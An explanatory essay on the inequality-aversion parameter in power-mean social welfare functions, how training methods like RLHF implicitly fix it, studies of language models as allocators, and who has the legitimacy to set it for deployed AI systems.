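# Who sets the inequality-aversion parameter of a deployed AI system

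## What is the inequality-aversion parameter, and what does changing it do?

The inequality-aversion parameter (ε) sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone worse off. At ε = 0, a gain counts the same whoever receives it. As ε rises, gains to worse-off people count for more, and as it approaches infinity, only the worst-off person counts. Economists have used the parameter since the 1970s to compare income distributions and tax schemes. Computer scientists now write it into the objectives of AI systems whose decisions affect many people at once, such as one that decides which members of a health programme get extra attention. Someone has to pick the value, and two people who agree on every fact about the members can still pick values that lead the system to opposite decisions.

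The inequality-aversion parameter belongs to a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's outcomes into one score so that a decision-maker can rank policies. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two people and two actions. Each person's utility is a number for how good the outcome is for them. One action gives the two people utilities of 3 and 0, and the other gives them 1 and 1. The first action ranks higher if the score is the sum of the utilities (3 to 2), but the second ranks higher if the score is the smaller utility (1 to 0).

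### The power mean

The sum and the minimum both belong to one family of rules, the power mean. For n people with positive outcomes x₁ to xₙ, the score is

((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p), where p = 1 − ε.

To compute it, raise each outcome to the power p, average the results, and undo the power at the end. Three members of the family have names:

- Utilitarian welfare is the case ε = 0 (p = 1), the plain average. For a fixed group of people it ranks policies exactly as the sum does.
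- Nash welfare is the case ε = 1 (p = 0). The formula itself breaks down there, because it would divide by zero, but its limit is the geometric mean: multiply the n outcomes and take the n-th root.
- Egalitarian welfare is the limit as ε goes to infinity (p goes to minus infinity), where the score is simply the smallest outcome.

*Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) points out that a plain average can be high because one person gains a great deal, whereas the geometric mean is highest when outcomes are both high and equal. The paper also lists the cases with p above 1, in which ε is negative and the rule favours the better off. It includes the extreme case, where only the best-off person counts, mainly for completeness.

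The parameter is also written as α, γ and other letters. The p notation runs in the opposite direction, so a lower p means more concern for the worse off. Engineers who allocate bandwidth in telecommunication networks call the family alpha fairness and often use the case ε = 1.

*A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) explains the parameter, ε, as a trade-off between two people. If the worse-off person gains one small unit, the score stays the same when the better-off person loses r^ε units, where r is the better-off person's outcome divided by the worse-off person's. A unit for someone with half the other person's income therefore counts about 1.4 times as much at ε = 0.5, twice as much at ε = 1, and four times as much at ε = 2.

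### Two policies for three people

Policy A gives three people incomes of 9, 9 and 3, and Policy B gives each of them 6. A has the larger total, 21 against 18, but the poorest person gets more under B. A's score falls as ε rises, while B scores 6 at every ε because any power mean of equal numbers is that same number.

| ε | Score of A | Score of B | Better policy | Worth of a unit to the person on 3, relative to a person on 9 |
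|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 6 | A | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.64 | 6 | A | 1.7 |
| 1 | 6.24 | 6 | A | 3 |
| 1.25 | 6.03 | 6 | A | 3.9 |
| 1.4 | 5.90 | 6 | B | 4.7 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 6 | B | 9 |
| infinity | 3.00 | 6 | B | no limit |

The rule switches from A to B near ε = 1.28. Governments have used both 1.25 and 1.4 for weighting money, and A's score drops by only about two per cent between those values. But the rule picks A at 1.25 and B at 1.4, which raises the income of the person at the bottom from 3 to 6.

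The scores can be read as incomes. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, an International Monetary Fund primer by Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), explains them using the economist Anthony Atkinson's idea of the equally-distributed-equivalent income. This is the income that, if everyone had it, an observer would find just as desirable as the actual unequal distribution. A scores 5.90 at ε = 1.4, so the observer regards 5.90 for everyone as exactly as good as 9, 9 and 3. The average under A is 7, so this observer would give up to nearly 16 per cent of all income to have the rest shared equally. Choosing B means giving up one seventh, a little over 14 per cent, so the observer chooses B. At ε = 1.25 the observer would give up at most just under 14 per cent, and so chooses A.

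### The number as a tolerable loss

Most people have no feeling for what ε = 1.25 means, so it is easier to ask how much waste they would accept when money is moved from rich to poor. In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun compared such a transfer to carrying money in a leaky bucket. In his example, one family has $45,000 a year and four families have $5,000 each. A tax takes $4,000 from the rich family, which would give each poor family $1,000 if nothing were lost. Some is lost to administrative costs and because taxes and transfers weaken the incentive to work. Okun would accept a loss of up to 60 per cent, which leaves $400 for each poor family. Gaspar and colleagues calculate that this limit implies an ε of about 0.43.

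A small transfer from a richer person to a poorer one breaks even when r^ε = 1/(1 − b), where r is the ratio of the richer person's income to the poorer person's and b is the share of the money lost in the transfer. If the richer person has twice the income, half of the money can be lost at ε = 1 and three quarters at ε = 2. The acceptable loss grows quickly with the income gap. Gaspar and colleagues calculate that an observer with ε = 2 accepts a loss of 99.8 per cent when the rich household has 25 times the income of the poor one. A value of ε that looks moderate for two neighbours can therefore look extreme for a whole country, and anyone who picks ε for a system should test it on the widest income gap the system will be used for.

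The step from A to B is also a leaky transfer, in which two people give up 3 units each and only 3 of those 6 units arrive. By the rule for small transfers, a leak of one half at an income ratio of three is acceptable once ε passes about 0.63, but B does not beat A until ε reaches 1.28. The thresholds differ because the rule holds only for the first small unit. As the incomes get closer, the extra weight on the poorer person shrinks, while half of every unit is still lost. At ε = 1, the best place to stop is 8, 8 and 4, which scores 6.35 and beats both A and B.

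So the effect of a given ε depends on the available options. An allocator with ε = 1 will help the person on 3 if it can choose any point between A and B, but not if A and B are the only options.

### Why this family, and why it does not settle the value

Researchers favour the power mean over the many other ways of combining outcomes because it follows from a few fairly mild conditions. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), a welfare analysis of automated decisions, lists four of them. If some people gain and nobody loses, the score must rise. Swapping two people's outcomes must leave the score unchanged. People whose outcomes are the same under both options must not affect which option ranks higher. Multiplying everyone's outcomes by the same factor, as when converting dollars to cents, must not change the ranking.

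*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) adds a continuity condition, which rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. The rule must then amount to adding up some power of each person's outcome, or its logarithm. Two further conditions concern only units. Doubling every outcome must double the score, and a population in which everyone has 1 must score 1. Under all these conditions, the rule is exactly a power mean.

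The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle is the condition that brings in fairness. Under it, moving a unit from a better-off person to a worse-off one never lowers the score, provided nothing is lost in the transfer and the giver doesn't end up the poorer of the two. Within the family, this rules out only values of p above 1, or equivalently negative values of ε. Someone can therefore accept every condition on the list and still hold that ε is 0.1, 1.4, or 50.

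Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, treat this freedom as a merit. Prioritarianism is the ethical view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. Adler and Norheim let the evaluator choose whatever degree of priority she judges reasonable. Chen and Hooker are less comfortable with this freedom, since they see no way to interpret the parameter apart from its role in the formula and no obvious way to tell which value suits a given application.

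One value, ε = 1, has a separate argument behind it. The mathematician John Nash derived it from conditions on a bargain between two people, and later theorists showed that certain rational bargaining procedures lead to the same result. Chen and Hooker doubt that this makes ε = 1 fair. Nash's proof requires that rescaling and shifting each person's utility separately leave the ranking unchanged. This requirement arguably discards the comparisons between people that a judgement of fairness needs. The bargaining argument also starts from what each party would have if talks failed, and an unfair starting point can produce an unfair bargain. Both objections seem right for an AI system that allocates things to people who never bargained with each other.

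The name "inequality aversion" also slightly overstates what the formula does. The family protects people at the bottom, but at ε = 1 and above it does not limit how well off people at the top can be. Chen and Hooker show that at ε = 1 an equal split can have the same score as an arbitrarily extreme one. For example, two people on 6 each score the same as one on 0.36 and the other on 100. Parfit, the philosopher most closely associated with prioritarianism, would not have objected to the lack of a limit in itself. In the lecture that Adler and Norheim summarise, he compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. No setting of ε will satisfy someone who thinks the gap between people is bad in itself, so they need a different function.

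### Money and well-being

In the example the outcomes were incomes, and ε put extra weight on money for the poor. There are two different reasons to do that. The first is that an extra coin usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The elasticity of marginal utility measures how fast that effect fades as income rises, so it describes how money affects people's lives. The second reason is moral. Even when two people's lives would improve equally, the improvement may matter more for the person whose life is going worse. In Parfit's terms, the first reason reflects the utilitarian belief in the diminishing marginal utility of resources, and the second reflects the prioritarian belief in the diminishing marginal moral importance of well-being.

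Parfit uses a case from Thomas Nagel to separate diminishing returns to money from aversion to inequality in well-being. A family can move to a city, where a healthy child would have a well-being of 20 and a child with a serious health condition 10, or to a suburb, where they would have 25 and 9. The total is larger in the suburb, 34 against 30, so a utilitarian would choose the suburb. Diminishing returns to money can't justify choosing the city, because the numbers already measure well-being. Only aversion to inequality in well-being can, and it must be fairly strong. On the power mean, the city ranks higher once ε reaches about 1.9.

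A developer therefore cannot apply a value estimated for money directly to well-being. Suppose, for simplicity, that well-being grows with the square root of income. Then a parameter of ε on well-being is equivalent to one of 0.5 + 0.5ε on incomes, where the first term comes from the diminishing usefulness of money and the second from the moral weight. Setting ε = 1.4 for well-being gives an effective value of only 1.2 for incomes, so policy A wins, whereas applying 1.4 directly to incomes makes policy B win. Conversely, if a money value already reflects diminishing returns, applying it to well-being scores that also reflect them counts the effect twice.

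Economists also use this formula to describe how a person feels about gambling with her own income, but Gaspar and colleagues warn in a footnote that it would be inappropriate to reuse an estimate of risk aversion as a measure of inequality aversion. How much a person will pay to avoid a bet is weak evidence of how much she thinks one stranger should give up for another.

The power mean uses ratios, so it needs a true zero, which is another difficulty for well-being but mostly not for incomes. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, describe which rules can still be used under weaker assumptions. If we can compare the size of gains between people but not their levels of well-being, we can use only the sum, so ε must be 0. If we can compare levels but not gains, we can use only the minimum and the maximum. The full range of ε is available only if statements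 such as "Bob is twice as satisfied as Alice" make sense.

If each of the three people in the example gets one extra unit under both policies, say a free school meal that the first count had left out, the incomes become 10, 10 and 4 under A and 7 each under B. At ε = 1.4 the rule picked B before, but it now picks A, which scores 7.09 against 7, even though ε has not changed. Designers who rate people's satisfaction from 0 to 10 choose where zero lies, so they partly decide what any ε will do. The power mean is also undefined for negative numbers, and for ε of 1 or more a single zero makes the whole score zero.

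### Where the number sits in an AI system

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a reward, which is a number the designers assign to what it does. When the system affects several people or groups, the designers can give each a separate reward function, but they then need a rule to combine the rewards into one objective. The inequality-aversion parameter is part of that rule. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) studies this set-up with the power mean as the rule. Training then searches for the policy (the system's whole way of choosing actions) with the highest combined score. The finished policy reflects the chosen value of the parameter, ε, although ε is not visible as a setting in its decisions.

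Kim and colleagues use the example of a public health programme with too few staff to contact every beneficiary. At each step the system decides whom to contact, and different reward functions favour different groups, such as older people or people on low incomes. The researchers report that small changes in p can sometimes lead to very different policies, but that most earlier work assumes a fixed value. They propose a policy portfolio, which is a small set of trained policies that includes a nearly optimal one for each value of p.

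The designers must also choose whether to apply the power mean to the outcome of each run and then average over runs, or to average each person's outcomes first and then apply the power mean. Suppose a lottery gives one of two people 9 and the other 1, with equal chances. Averaging first gives each person an expected 5, so the score is 5 at any ε, while scoring each run first gives 3 at ε = 1. Kim and colleagues note that scoring each run first suits cases where a single execution matters most, and averaging first suits systems that repeat their decisions many times. Scoring each run first looks right for a decision that a person faces once, such as an organ transplant, and it gives ε a much larger effect on the score.

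Berdoz and Wattenhofer build the power mean into their definition of an aligned system. They imagine an agent that sets tax rates and public spending. Its reward for each action is the expected power mean of citizens' utilities in the resulting state, and they call the agent aligned if it always acts to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards over time. Under this definition, two agents with different values of ε can both be perfectly aligned and still govern differently.

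Researchers have also begun to use objectives of this form for language models. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) examines when a generative AI tool should ask its user a question before responding, and uses the family with parameter values from 0 to infinity to see how the best policy changes across a population of users. *GTAlign* (2025) fixes the Nash-like case in its training objective, as the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's. Because this formula balances a model against the person it serves, it shows where a developer would specify the parameter but has little bearing on fairness among people.

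Whether someone can change that number depends on their role. The developer trains the system and writes the objective. The deployer, which may be a hospital, a ministry or a charity, puts the system to use. The user operates it, and the affected people are those whose outcomes it changes. These groups often overlap. In the health programme, the organisation's staff both train the policy and decide whether to run it, while the beneficiaries are only affected by it. With a general-purpose assistant, the groups are more separate. A manager who asks a chatbot to draft a holiday rota is the user, and the colleagues on the rota are affected people who may never know that the system was involved.

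The people affected have the most at stake in the parameter's value, and their interests conflict. In the choice between policies A and B, the person who would get 3 does better if the value is above 1.28, while the two who would get 9 do better if it is below 1.28.

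## What happens when nobody sets it on purpose?

A system can make this trade-off even if nobody chose a value for ε. If it picks policy A over policy B from the last section, it behaves as though ε were below 1.28.

Large language models are the main case. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and no step of that method involves deciding how much extra weight to give worse-off people. The method still combines many people's conflicting preferences into one system, and it favours some of those people over others.

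### How pooled comparisons merge people who disagree

In RLHF, annotators read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer pools the marks, usually ignoring who made which. A separate reward model then learns to score every answer. If two answers score r and s, the predicted share of people who prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(s − r)). The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

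The reward model merges annotators' preferences into one score per answer. If 60 of 100 annotators firmly prefer one answer and 40 firmly prefer the other, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 100 were nearly indifferent and each picked the first answer 60 per cent of the time, so it can't be used to tell a deep split from a mild consensus.

When there are more than two answers, the scores rank them by Borda count, the average share of head-to-head comparisons that each answer wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the proof. Say 60 annotators rank three answers P, Q, R and the other 40 rank them Q, R, P. If they compare every pair equally often, P wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, Q wins 70 per cent and R wins 20 per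 cent. Q comes top, although most annotators put P first. Without R in the comparisons, P would have beaten Q by 60 to 40. So the developer's choice of which answers to compare can decide which group gets its way. The review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that averaging under this rule will dilute the strong preferences of large groups, and that the rare but important preferences of small groups will disappear.

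No value of ε matches what this training rule does. Suppose ten people label decisions that affect themselves, and each always marks the option that gives them more. One option gives nine of them 6 and the tenth 1, while the other gives all ten 5.6. The first option gets nine of the ten labels, but its average is only 5.5, so every ε from 0 upwards ranks it second. In another case, one option gives nine people 5 and the tenth 9, while the other gives all ten 5.1. The equal option gets nine of the ten labels, but its average is lower, 5.1 against 5.4, and a power mean ranks it first only once ε passes about 6. The rule acts like a negative ε in the first case and a very high one in the second, because it counts how many people prefer each option and largely ignores how much each person has at stake. Real annotators waver over close calls, so their labels do carry a little information about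 strength of feeling.

These ten people were at least labelling their own outcomes. Annotators usually judge answers meant for other people, and anyone affected who never labels anything has no weight of their own.

### Who gains and who loses

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate how pooled training treats each person. It describes every option by a list of features, such as the years of life a kidney patient would gain, and every person by the weight she puts on each feature. A system's impact is the list of how much of each feature it tends to bring about, in total, over all the decisions it will face, compared with a coin toss between the options. A person's welfare is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by her weight on that feature.

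They show that an RLHF system trained on pooled labels affects everyone's welfare, on average, as if it answered each query by drawing an annotator at random and following that person's choice. This assumes that people's preferences add up over the chosen features, and that the system receives the same mix of queries in use as in training. Each person's weight, meaning her chance of being drawn, is then her share of the labels.

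The random draw and the Borda count describe different ways of using the same scores. A system that always gives the top-scoring answer sides with a nine-to-one majority every time, while one that varies its answers in line with the scores sides with the minority about one time in ten. The amount of randomness the developer leaves in the answers therefore matters to minorities. It also affects whether contributors can gain by cheating. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that contributors who understand the rule can shape the outcome through their labels, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody gains by misreporting under the random version if annotators never waver.

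Even in the random version, if a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, the system mostly follows the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that there is no limit to how much of the achievable total welfare this can waste.

### Turning limits on harm into training rules

The same framework lets a designer forbid such losses directly. She sets a floor for each person's welfare, for instance zero, so that nobody does worse than under coin tosses, and then chooses the impact with the highest total welfare among those that respect every floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this impact also maximises an ordinary weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with extra weight on exactly those people who would otherwise fall below their floor. Each person's extra weight equals the total welfare lost for each small unit by which the designer raises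 that person's floor. To protect a group, she replaces one person's preferences with the group's average. If she sets the floor at the highest level that everyone can reach together, she gets egalitarian welfare, with total welfare as a tie-breaker.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that preference training can reproduce any weighted average of people's preferences if the developer weights each person's labels separately on each query. To do this, the developer has to know who gave which label. When everyone's labels count equally and anonymously, at most one compromise is available, whichever queries the developer picks.

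Under a power mean with positive ε, a person's weight falls smoothly as her outcome improves, whereas a floor gives no extra weight to someone just above it and gives someone held at it whatever weight is needed to keep them there. Unlike power means, floors also work when welfare measured against a coin toss is negative, but someone still has to choose how high to set the floor.

Wojtowicz and colleagues try the method on four sets of real choices:

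- Kidney allocation, where respondents choose between two patients described by five features.
- Food donations, where 19 people with different roles in a Pittsburgh-style food-rescue programme choose between recipients.
- Moral Machine, an online survey of trolley problems about whom a vehicle should spare.
- Community Alignment, where 2,387 annotators choose between language-model answers.

On Community Alignment, both pooled RLHF and the system that maximises total welfare leave some annotators worse off than coin tosses would. Floors remove those losses but lower the average, which falls further as the floor rises. Nearly all of that drop comes from a small number of people whose floors bind. A system that follows a randomly drawn participant, with equal chances for all, gives up an estimated 15.7 per cent of total welfare for kidneys, 26.0 per cent for Community Alignment, 31.0 per cent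 for food donations and 41.8 per cent for Moral Machine. The last figure is the least reliable, because the fitted preferences predict only 60.1 per cent of a Moral Machine participant's other choices, against 87.8 per cent for kidneys.

"Welfare" here means satisfaction with the system's decisions. In the kidney data, a respondent who loses out is one who thinks the system picked the wrong patient. The calculation leaves out the patients' own welfare, so a minimum level of welfare for every respondent guarantees nothing to the people waiting for a kidney.

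### What language models do as allocators

Researchers have also studied how finished models divide things up, without looking at how they were trained. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller models of very different ability. They treated each task as a job opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks counted as better off. Each of the 63 simulations had 50 tasks and ran for about 100 rounds, because the allocator had to reassign a task when a recipient failed.

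The return is the number of successes divided by the cost of all attempts. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when a single recipient gets them all. The overall score multiplies return by equality. The researchers also ran simple rules for comparison, and some of the results were:

| Allocator | Equality | Return | Score |
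|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: recipients with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok-4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

All 20 models spread the tasks less evenly than random choice did, and Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian. Their results support a weaker claim, because an allocator that maximised only return could have reached 122, and the best model reached 69. Grok-4 had both a lower return and a less equal spread than the rule that favours whoever has had the fewest tasks, so a trade-off between return and equality can't explain its choices. Some of the inequality looks like error.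 The researchers found that models near the top of a popular chat ranking tended to rely on initial ability ratings more than on how recipients actually performed. The allocators also saw only the three most recent rounds.

"Utilitarian" describes this result only loosely. The number of tasks is the same however the allocator spreads them, apart from repeats after failures, so the recipients' total "welfare" hardly changes. The conflict is between equality among the recipients and output that benefits someone else.

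The shifts under different instructions are more informative than the averages. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its return rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-High shifted in the same direction. A deployer who shortens the output to save money can therefore change who gets what without meaning to. In another test, the researchers added social pressure to the instructions for ten of the models. Promising rewards for equal distribution and threatening penalties for inequality each raised equality by 0.08 on average, and lowered the return by 7.28 and 6.26 respectively. Claude Sonnet 4's equality score changed the most under the threat of penalties, rising from 0.49 to about 0.72. Appealing to fairness for its own sake raised average equality by only 0.02.

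### Budgets, appeals and pirates

Other tests measure different things, and their results don't give a consistent account of the models' values. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany, six times each per country. On average, the models gave pensions 15.3 per cent in Spain and 14.1 per cent in Germany, compared with 40 to 45 per cent in real European budgets. They gave housing about 8.7 per cent in Spain, compared with a real figure of about 2 per cent. The models also differed from one another, with Claude giving Spanish pensions 25.6 per cent and GPT-4o giving them 7.9 per cent. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7 to 24 per cent across identical requests. GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced almost the same budget for both countries.

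The authors suggest that the models reflect public debate, where housing gets more attention than pensions. The request may also explain the result. It listed 72 budget lines, seven for housing and five for pensions, so spreading money evenly over the lines would give housing 9.7 per cent and pensions 6.9 per cent. It also mentioned housing problems in both countries. Actual spending is not a standard of fairness, and moving money from pensions to housing could help or hurt the worst off, depending on who draws the pensions and who gets the housing. These figures are therefore not clear evidence about ε.

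*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk 2026) studies something closer to an allocation between people. In it, 14 models divided $10,000 among people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the appeals differed only in the name, the models overwhelmingly split the money equally. They gave more to people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had brought it on themselves, for instance through drinking. This effect was several times larger than any racial or gender gap, in some cases about ten times. The power mean cannot represent this effect, because its score depends only on outcomes and not on how anyone came to be poor. Many people think the cause matters, and Lukk takes no position on whether models should copy them.

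*Fair Like Us?*, an audit by Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), had each model play one of four pirates dividing ten items and say whether its share was acceptable or whether it would swap. The models answered the same questions that 150 people had answered earlier. The main models agreed with the people's answers between 55 and 67 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, agreed about 61 per cent of the time. The models nearly always accepted a share when no other pirate's looked better to them, but they accepted divisions that fell short of this far less often than people did. When every share was visible, people accepted 86 per cent of comparable divisions and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19 per cent.

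This strictness does not contradict the task-allocation results, because a model that turns down unequal shares for itself may still assign tasks unequally to others. Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the wording of the task largely determined the standard they used. The models tended to compare a share with an equal fraction or with the other shares when asked whether it was acceptable, but they mostly reasoned about their own gain when asked whether they wanted to swap.

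### Can one ε describe this behaviour?

An ε fitted to one set of choices is useful only if it predicts the next set. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested something similar on Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. They estimated how much weight each model put on its own payoff, the other player's payoff, the gap between the two and the environment, first from 15 choice tests, most of them standard in economics, and then from three games about shared resources. Their method accounts for short-sighted planning and random slips, so that not every error is counted as a preference. The weights from the choice tests did not consistently predict play in the games, though weights fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others.

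So the models show some consistency, but it carries over unevenly. Their weight on the payoff gap is also a different quantity from ε, because it applies to the absolute difference between the model's payoff and another player's. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses two numbers to describe the model Gemma in a game where one player offers a split and the other accepts or rejects it. They are about 0.45 for dislike of getting less than the other player and about 0.54 for dislike of getting more. In people, the first is usually larger.

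On this evidence, an ε fitted to a language model describes one version of the model with one set of instructions on one kind of task. It may still be a useful summary within those limits, but applying it to a new task, or to the same task with a shorter output limit, would be a guess.

### Who answers for a default that no one documented?

Accountability requires someone who can explain a choice and be made to change it. When the default is undocumented, several parties have each made part of the choice, but each can truthfully say it did not pick ε. The developer decided who would label answers and how to count the labels. The deployer wrote the instructions, set the output limit and decided how to pose the question.

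Not having set the parameter on purpose is a poor defence. Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that explicit weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, but point out that pooled training already sets the weights through who enters the labelling pool. They leave open who should decide. Each party can still answer for the part it controlled, and now that researchers have published tests of such defaults, not testing is also a decision. A human official who signs off on the result is only a partial safeguard. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people who talked to a politically slanted model changed how they divided a budget to move closer to its slant, largely without noticing.

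Han and colleagues recommend that designers treat the wording of the question as part of the system, and have the model report which standard of fairness it applied. Such reports are easy to collect, but the gap that Abels and colleagues found between test answers and play is a reason not to rely on them alone. A deployer can also run the system exactly as it will be used on pairs like policies A and B, widen the gap between rich and poor step by step, and record the point at which the choice changes. Claimants can't do this for themselves, because each sees only one decision and a default of this kind shows up only across many.

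## What would entitle anyone to set it?

Someone who loses out under a chosen value of ε can object that the value is wrong. She can also object that whoever chose it had no right to choose for her, and that objection can be sound even when the value is good. Similarly, a stranger who calculated your fair share of tax exactly would still have no right to collect it, and a parliament may have the right to pass a bad tax law.

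The stranger lacks legitimacy, which here means the right to decide for others. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the word in a sociological sense, in which power is legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe that its holders exercise it rightfully. A survey can measure that belief but can't show that the belief is correct.

### The argument from disagreement

The case for demanding a right to decide, and not just a sensible number, has four steps:

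1. The value of ε decides who gains and who loses.
2. Neither the facts nor the axioms behind the power mean settle the value.
3. Reasonable people disagree about it.
4. So whoever sets it needs a right to decide as well as a good answer.

The value of ε affects who gains only when changing it reorders the available options, as it does for policies A and B between 1.25 and 1.4. Other allocators may face options that rank the same way at every plausible value. A deployer can check by running last year's cases at several values and counting the people whose outcomes change. If no outcomes change, disputing who may set ε has little practical point until the options change.

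The axioms allow any ε from 0 upwards, and facts about what money does for people at different incomes don't fix the moral weight. One way to try to settle the matter is a rule for acting under moral uncertainty called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which Steingrüber and Baum (2025) discuss in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. The chooser gives each moral view a probability, multiplies it by how highly that view rates an option, and picks the option with the largest sum. Suppose an official is torn between ε = 0 and ε = 2. Policy A scores 7 on the first value and 5.4 on the second, and B scores 6 on both. If we treat scores as comparable between the two views, which is debatable, the rule picks A when she gives ε = 0 a probability above 37.5 per cent and B when she gives it less. People who used to argue about ε would then argue about her probabilities.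 Gabriel (2020) makes the same point in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, that anyone who uses such a method must still convince others who hold different but equally reasonable probabilities.

People who understand the options can still disagree about ε. In *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of ‘Fairer’ Algorithms*, Webb, Davoust and colleagues asked 106 postgraduates and professionals to choose between five algorithms for giving 48 imaginary students places on ten courses, each of which every student had rated from 1 to 7. One algorithm maximised the sum of the ratings, which corresponds to ε = 0. Another maximised the lowest rating that any student ended up with, which corresponds to ε = infinity. Two more were versions of these that gave extra weight to students with good grades, and the last let students choose in order of their grades. The researchers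 found fewer than five comments that suggested a misunderstanding, but participants reached no consensus, and long focus group discussions brought them no closer to one.

However, 77 per cent of the choices went to the two algorithms that guaranteed everyone a minimum, and only 17 per cent to the two that maximised a sum. Participants divided much more evenly over whether grades should count, which ε cannot represent. The study offered only the two ends of the scale, so it can't show how people would have spread out between, say, 1 and 2. On this evidence, reasonable people do differ about ε, but perhaps less than they do about what else should matter.

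The conclusion also requires the assumption that nobody may impose a contested answer on others without some right to do so. Steingrüber and Baum notice a tension, since a person too unsure of her ethics to pick an ε seems oddly sure that coercion is wrong. They suggest that she may be confident that coercion needs a justification while remaining unsure about much else. That seems right, since people who disagree over whether ε should be 1.25 or 1.4 mostly agree that a stranger may not settle the question by force.

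Steingrüber and Baum also think that moral certainty would remove the problem, because the chooser could then show that the value she chose was correct. Gabriel doubts this. He follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will continue to disagree about what is valuable, and that evidence and reasoning alone are unlikely to bring them to agree. Building even a true doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it. The example of the tax collector with perfect arithmetic suggests that Gabriel is right.

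The argument doesn't apply to every allocation. A woman who gives away her own savings needs nobody's permission to favour the poorest applicant, even if others dispute her reasons. That changes if she is handing out other people's money, or if the applicants have a claim to the money and nowhere else to go.

### Where could the right come from?

The democratic answer is that people who must live under one value and can't agree on it should each have an equal say in choosing it. Steingrüber and Baum describe this as a political justification that takes the place of the missing theoretical one. Nobody has to prove that 1.4 is the true value, because the people who live with it took part in setting it. Abiri uses Meta's Oversight Board to show what is missing without that say. The board is a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasoning.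 It can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta's power over public speech. Similarly, a developer's careful, published method for choosing ε could make the choice less arbitrary, but it wouldn't justify the developer's power to make it.

Gathering many people's judgements is not enough to fill that gap. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that crowdsourced judgements, RLHF and constitutional AI (training a model on a written list of principles) all fail to give political legitimacy to a morally controversial output. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into a system, and that experts or the public could supply the values for any of them. Both points weaken a developer's claim that its pool of annotators gives it a mandate.

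Democratic rules such as one person one vote rest on moral assumptions that somebody could reasonably reject, so a democratic procedure has to be justified before it can justify a value for the parameter. Everyone might also accept "some priority for the worse off" without agreeing on a number. A vote can produce a number, but if the three people affected by policies A and B vote on their own case, A wins by two to one. If votes count equally and people vote out of self-interest, the worst off will lose whenever they are a minority.

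Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the call doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompted it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to sceptics more generally, listing eight common arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions. Himmelreich's proposal suits a ministry, which already answers to a legislature and the courts and hardly needs a new forum for every parameter. It is harder to see how it helps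 with a private developer whose model serves many countries, since no public administration is responsible for the choice.

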